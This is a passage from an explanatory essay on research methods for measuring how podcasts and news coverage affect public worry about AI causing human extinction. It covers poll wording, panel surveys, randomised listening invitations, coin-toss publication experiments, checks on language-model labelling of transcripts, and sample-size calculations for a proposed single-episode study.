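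The second poll also showed that naming a danger can make people more worried. Before it mentioned any cause, 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race. When it then asked about specific causes, 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending the human race, although all of them should have been among the 43 per cent. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent).

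Repeating the same question avoids changes in wording, but results can still vary by chance. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for the 6-point rise was nearly 6 points. Different pollsters can also get different answers in the same weeks. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47 per cent expected AI's effects on society to be negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 42 per cent for a similar question about AI's impact on the United States over ten years.

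The word "concerned" is ambiguous. A person who thinks extinction would be terrible but very unlikely could reasonably answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned". It is better to ask separately how likely people think extinction is and how much they worry about it. The question should also specify who is at risk. In a survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6 per cent called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 per cent called it that risky for the average American.

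These problems matter most when researchers compare one poll with another. In an experiment, both groups answer the same questions in the same order, so a question that exaggerates fear will usually do so equally in both.

### Worry, priorities and knowledge

Worry about AI and the priority people give it need separate measures, since only 6 per cent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A measure of priority should make people choose between issues, as this poll did, because otherwise they can call AI, crime and hospitals all "very important". The question should also come before any mention of AI, because people who have just been asked about extinction already have AI in mind.

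Polls may also be bad at predicting when an issue will become a priority. Jain compared AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular beforehand, but polls gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. A measure of salience taken the day after a podcast would miss an effect that only appears when something goes wrong.

Knowledge seems much easier to change. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. They recruited readers from its homepage and showed them a copy of the site in which one story was either true or false. For example, some were told that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others that it had risen. The researchers corrected the false stories straight afterwards.

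Of the readers who saw the true story, 68.5 per cent correctly answered that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 per cent of those who saw the false one. Yet the stories had almost no effect on how safe people felt walking alone after dark, or whether they supported facial recognition cameras in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap gave similar results. Each of the four experiments had between 3,251 and 4,296 participants.

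One short news item is a weak test of whether the media can change feelings, and a three-hour interview might change them much more. Still, a listener who can repeat a guest's estimate of the odds of extinction has not necessarily become more worried. Questions about facts can check that people heard an episode, but they can't replace questions about worry.

### What the host said

Researchers also need to know an episode's message, because the label "about AI risk" fits an episode whose host warns of extinction as well as one whose host laughs at the idea. For each passage, a useful coding scheme would record whether the speaker is the host or a guest, and whether they make the danger sound more or less serious, accept or dispute a company's safety claim, and suggest any action.

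Language models make it practical to label thousands of hours of talk. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *The Joe Rogan Effect*, collected transcripts of Joe Rogan's podcast from December 2011 to August 2025 and divided them into 466,328 overlapping passages of 256 words. A language model then labelled each passage for support for or opposition to Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and for other political content. The labels show that Rogan's programme favoured Sanders until 2020 and Trump later. But each label covers everyone speaking in the passage, so a guest's praise can be counted as the host's.

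People need to check such labels, and a simple percentage of agreement can be misleading when the subject is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages warn of AI catastrophe. A model finds 160 of them but wrongly flags 196 of the other 9,800. It has labelled 97.6 per cent of passages correctly, but more than half of the 356 it flagged contain no warning, and a model that flagged nothing would score 98 per cent.

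Researchers can check a model's labels by having at least two people label a sample without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The sample should include plenty of passages the model flagged and some it didn't. They can then report what share of real warnings the model found and what share of its flags were right. If the people often disagree with each other, the categories are probably too vague for a model to apply either. The labelling should also happen before anyone knows how things turned out, unlike the rating of Hannity's and Carlson's scripts.

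### Who heard it

Download counts do not show who listened, and people's memories are unreliable. A survey that asks which episodes people have heard can include one that doesn't exist, to estimate how many people claim to have heard episodes they haven't. Tracking software measures exposure better. Ash and colleagues used a panel whose members let a research company log what they watch on YouTube and play on Spotify. Men accounted for 83.4 per cent of the panel's time watching Rogan, and for 88.5 per cent among members aged 28 or under.

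Tracking what people play on their phones also has limits. The log records that a phone played an episode, but not whether the owner was listening. Asking the owner a few factual questions about the episode would solve most of this problem. People who agree to tracking may also differ from those who refuse.

Listeners and non-listeners would not be comparable even with perfect records, because people choose their podcasts. Someone who is becoming anxious about AI may look for interviews about it, and the host would then seem to have caused the anxiety.

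### Randomly inviting people to listen

Randomly inviting people to listen solves this problem. Chmel and colleagues used this approach, called an encouragement design, with social media creators. As with the gym passes, dividing the difference in opinion between the invited and uninvited groups by their difference in listening gives the effect on people who listened because of the invitation.

The calculation assumes that the invitation affects worry only by getting people to listen. An email headed "Will AI kill us all?" would break that assumption, because it could frighten people who never listen. The invitation should therefore name the programme but not its topic.

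Sometimes a chance circumstance takes the place of an invitation, as sunset times did in the study of Hannity and Carlson. Ash and colleagues found another in Rogan's second job as a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), which stages fights in different cities. When it holds a fight in a city, local searches for Rogan rise, and young men there spend more time on his podcast.

The researchers measured how young men's voting in party primaries changed after a local fight, and compared this with the change among women and older people in the same places. After a fight, more young men voted in Democratic primaries in 2016 and 2020, when Sanders was a candidate, and in Republican primaries in 2024, when Trump was on the ballot. Motor races and boxing matches had no such effect.

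The fights could influence young men independently of Rogan. UFC's chief executive, Dana White, has campaigned for Trump, which could also explain the Republican result, though not the earlier one in favour of Sanders. The tracking data begin only in 2023, so for the Sanders years the evidence that fights drew attention to Rogan comes from searches, not listening. But it is hard to think of a reason other than Rogan why the same sport would push young men first towards Sanders and then towards Trump. The study is good evidence that one podcast host can affect what people do, even on a subject that takes up only a small part of his programme.

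This method would be difficult to apply to AI. Voter files cover millions of people across most states, but nobody collects local data on fear of AI at anything close to that scale.

### Tossing a coin for the publication date

Researchers can also randomise when a message appears and leave the audience alone. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White persuaded American news outlets to let them do this, after about three years of negotiation and trial runs. Thirty-three mostly small outlets, including *The Nation* and *The Progressive*, took part in the main experiments.

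For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Two to five outlets volunteered to cover it together and agreed on a narrower subject, which for immigration could be protests over the legal status of people brought to the country as children. The outlets prepared about one article each and kept full control over the content, except that they could not cover breaking news because the articles had to be able to wait.

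The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks when they expected similar news. They avoided weeks with a scheduled event in the policy area, such as a presidential speech on immigration. They tossed a coin to choose the week when the articles would appear, usually on a Tuesday. In the other week the outlets published as normal. Any difference between the weeks, averaged over many tosses, should therefore come from the articles.

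The outlets kept closely to the plan. They published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in the chosen weeks, about three more than the average of 7.72 in the other weeks. The researchers counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, not only about the articles' own subject. Posts rose by 19.4 per cent, or about 4,400, on the first day. The effect then shrank and was gone by the sixth day. Over the week, there were 13,166 extra posts as a result, or nearly 4,500 for every extra article.

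The increase was 10.4 per cent relative to the whole week's posts. King and colleagues' figure of 62.7 per cent is relative to the posts on a single average day. The increase was about the same among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people in different regions. It came from more people joining in, since the number of different authors rose by 23.9 per cent on the first day.

The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles had taken. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because people who already agreed with the articles may have become more willing to post. The experiment therefore shows that a few small outlets can change what people talk about, which is closer to salience than to concern.

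The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Each coin toss involved the whole country but counted as a single experiment, so to save money the researchers stopped once the result became statistically significant, after 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. Stopping at that point tends to produce overestimates. The researchers tested their stopping rule with simulations, but acknowledge that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice their estimate. They had also chosen quiet weeks, when a few articles probably face less competition.

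Podcast hosts could copy the method. An interview about whether anyone can control superintelligent AI can usually wait a week, so a host who records several episodes in advance loses little by letting a coin toss decide their order. But one host with one episode would supply only one toss, and it took 35 to detect an effect of three articles on public discussion. A group of hosts would have to take part for a year or more, and they might struggle to find two consecutive weeks with little AI news.

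### When news breaks in the middle of a survey

If an event like Jacob Coxon's resignation happens unexpectedly during a survey, researchers can compare people interviewed before it with people interviewed after it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández reviewed more than 40 such studies in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. Their own example is the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015. Interviewers for the European Social Survey were already working in France, so the survey includes answers about satisfaction with the government from before and after the attack.

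The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that nothing else affecting the answers changed at the same time. A terrorist attack brings speeches, arguments and heavy news coverage, so a study will usually measure the effect of the whole package. Unrelated events on the same day are a bigger problem. Opinion may also have been drifting already, in which case almost any date would seem to divide a less worried group from a more worried one. Sometimes the person behind the event also chooses when it happens, as when a newspaper times a scandal to do the most damage.

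The other assumption is that the date of someone's interview is unrelated to their opinions. This can fail because interviewers often finish one region before moving to the next, and people who are hard to reach answer late. An event may also change who agrees to take part. After a week of headlines about extinction, people who worry about AI might be more willing to answer a survey about it.

Muñoz and colleagues recommend checking whether the early and late groups differ in age, region and other characteristics, and whether opinion was already changing before the event. Researchers can also check which groups changed their opinions. In an example from the Pew Research Center's *When the unexpected happens, what's a survey researcher to do?*, a centre-right party won an election while interviews were under way. Satisfaction with democracy then rose among people on the right but not among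 those on the left. A difference in who answered late is unlikely to explain that pattern.

A survey about AI that was running on the day Coxon resigned could have measured the combined effect of that day's news, but not Rogan's share of it. The method works best for commentators when they say something new on a day when nobody else does, and when the survey also records whether respondents follow their programme.

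### Interviewing the same people again

A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, so it can show which individuals changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults about AI in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 48.9 to 60.6 per cent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 2.4, but both changes could have been due to chance.

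Interviewing the same people again makes such estimates more precise because it removes lasting differences between people. The 95 per cent range for the rise in opposition to data centres was 9.0 to 16.1 points when measured as changes within the same people, but would have been 6.9 to 16.6 points if the two samples had been entirely separate. The centre would have needed almost 90 per cent more interviews to get as narrow a range from separate samples.

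The survey had no questions about extinction or podcasts, so it can't be used to measure any host's effect. Adding both would help, but a national panel contains few followers of any one programme. If 5 per cent of adults listen to a host, a sample of 1,320 includes about 66 of them, and the margin of error for a group that small is at least 12 percentage points. A panel meant to measure one commentator's effect would have to recruit extra listeners. Interviewing people repeatedly could also distort the results, because answering questions about AI catastrophe may lead them to notice news about it.

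### How many people a study needs

Small effects require surprisingly large samples. Suppose researchers expect a podcast to raise the share of people who are worried about extinction from 44 to 47 per cent. The number of people they need in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the share without the podcast and *p*₂ the share with it. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. One is to accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the other is to want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that does exist. (It is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the corresponding values of the normal distribution.)

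The expression in square brackets is 0.44 × 0.56 + 0.47 × 0.53, or 0.4955. The squared difference is 0.03², or 0.0009. The formula gives about 4,300 people per group, or 8,600 in all. Because the difference is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

If everyone in the invited group listens and nobody in the other group does, a 3-point effect appears as a 3-point difference between the groups. If the invitation raises the share who listen by only 30 percentage points, the difference shrinks to 0.9 points and the study needs about 48,000 people per group. Doubling that increase cuts the required sample to a quarter, so money is usually better spent on persuading more participants to listen than on recruiting more participants.

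National polls are much worse at detecting a commentator's effect. If a host reaches 5 per cent of adults and makes 5 per cent of those listeners newly worried, the national figure rises by a quarter of a point. Detecting that would take two polls of about 620,000 people each. The host would have to make 60 per cent of listeners newly worried to raise the national figure by 3 points through the audience alone. If the national figure jumps after a famous interview, most of the jump must have come from other coverage, including other people's reports of the interview.

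Interviewing the same people repeatedly reduces the sample a study needs, and the reduction is larger when their later answers correlate more strongly with their earlier ones. In the Annenberg panel, this correlation was between 0.55 and 0.66 for the reported questions. Reducing the answers to yes or no weakens the correlation, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for the correlation when the measure is whether someone is worried. In a randomised experiment, adjusting for earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation. In a simple before-and-after comparison, using one panel instead of two separate polls multiplies it by 1 − *r*.

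| Situation | Visible effect | People needed | With repeated interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, everyone assigned to listen does | 3 points | 4,300 per group | 3,200 per group |
| Experiment, invitation makes 30 per cent more people listen | 0.9 points | 48,000 per group | 36,000 per group |
| National polls, host reaches 5 per cent of adults | 0.25 points | 620,000 per poll | 310,000 in one panel |

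These figures assume simple random samples. Pollsters usually have to give some people's answers more weight than others', which reduces precision. The Annenberg Public Policy Center calculates that weighting increased the variance of its summer results by 67 per cent, so its 1,320 interviews were only as precise as about 790 from a simple random sample. With the same weighting, the 4,300 in the table would rise to about 7,200.

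Salience is especially hard to measure because so few people name AI as a top issue. Detecting a rise in that share from 6 to 7 per cent, a large relative change, would take about 9,500 people per group.

### A study of one podcast episode

A host who is willing to delay releasing interviews for a few weeks could make a convincing study possible. Suppose the host has recorded two unreleased interviews, each two hours long, one about AI catastrophe and the other about an unrelated topic such as sleep or ancient Rome. The researchers recruit people who have listened to the programme at least three times in the past two months, since regular listeners are the audience whose trust might matter.

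Participants first answer a survey on several topics, including AI. A week later, a computer randomly assigns half of them to each episode. Everyone gets the same invitation, which offers $20 for listening to an unreleased episode and does not name its subject. A private link records how much each person plays. Participants answer the survey again the next day and four weeks later. The host waits until after the final survey to release the AI episode so that the comparison group can't hear it before then.

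| What the survey measures | How |
|---|---|
| Salience | Name the two most important problems facing the country, before any mention of AI |
| Concern | Worry about AI causing mass death or permanent loss of human control, from 0 to 10 |
| Expected likelihood | The percentage chance that this happens by 2050 |
| Trust | How believable a real company's statement that its newest model is safe seems, from 0 to 10 |
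| Knowledge | Three facts from each episode |
| Action | How to divide a $5 bonus between oneself, an AI safety campaign and two other charities |

The researchers should name one main result in advance, because measuring six outcomes twice would produce twelve results, and one of them could look striking by chance. The best choice is worry after four weeks. Next-day answers would be more likely to show an effect, but some of it might be politeness or a passing mood.

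Researchers also have to decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter. A reasonable limit is a quarter of a point on the 0 to 10 scale. The local weather presenters' climate reports raised concern by 0.45 points on a scale of the same length, measured immediately, and about half of such an effect might last a month. If answers have the usual standard deviation for such scales, about 2.5 points, a rise of a quarter of a point would mean that about 4 per cent of listeners newly count as worried.

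Suppose that 70 per cent of participants finish their episode and that their earlier and later answers on the full scale correlate at 0.6. The study then needs about 2,240 people per group to complete the last survey. If a fifth of participants drop out, it has to recruit 5,600 people in total, and the listening payments could cost up to $112,000. The main comparison includes everyone assigned to each episode, whether they listened or not. Dividing the difference by 0.7 gives the effect on those who listened.

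The researchers should conclude that the episode had no effect only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for listeners lies between −0.25 and +0.25 points. A statistically non-significant result is not enough, because small or badly run studies often miss real effects. With a sample of this size, the interval would fall within that range if the estimated effect was smaller than about 0.11 points in either direction. An estimated rise of more than about 0.17 points would be statistically significant by the usual standard, and a rise between about 0.11 and 0.17 points would be inconclusive.

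This comparison would show whether the episode worries people, but not whether the host adds anything to the guest's arguments. To test that, a third group could hear the same guest answer the same questions from an unknown interviewer. If the host's presence accounted for half of a quarter-point effect, detecting that half would take about four times as many people per group, so it would make sense to run the two-group study first.

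A finding of no effect would apply only to this episode and these listeners. Regular listeners may already have heard the host's opinions on AI many times, so the researchers should check separately whether people who knew little about the subject changed more, as they did at the Harvard event. The researchers should also check the listening records and the answers to the factual questions before interpreting the result. If most of the AI group stopped listening after ten minutes, the study would not show whether the episode's arguments could worry someone who heard them.
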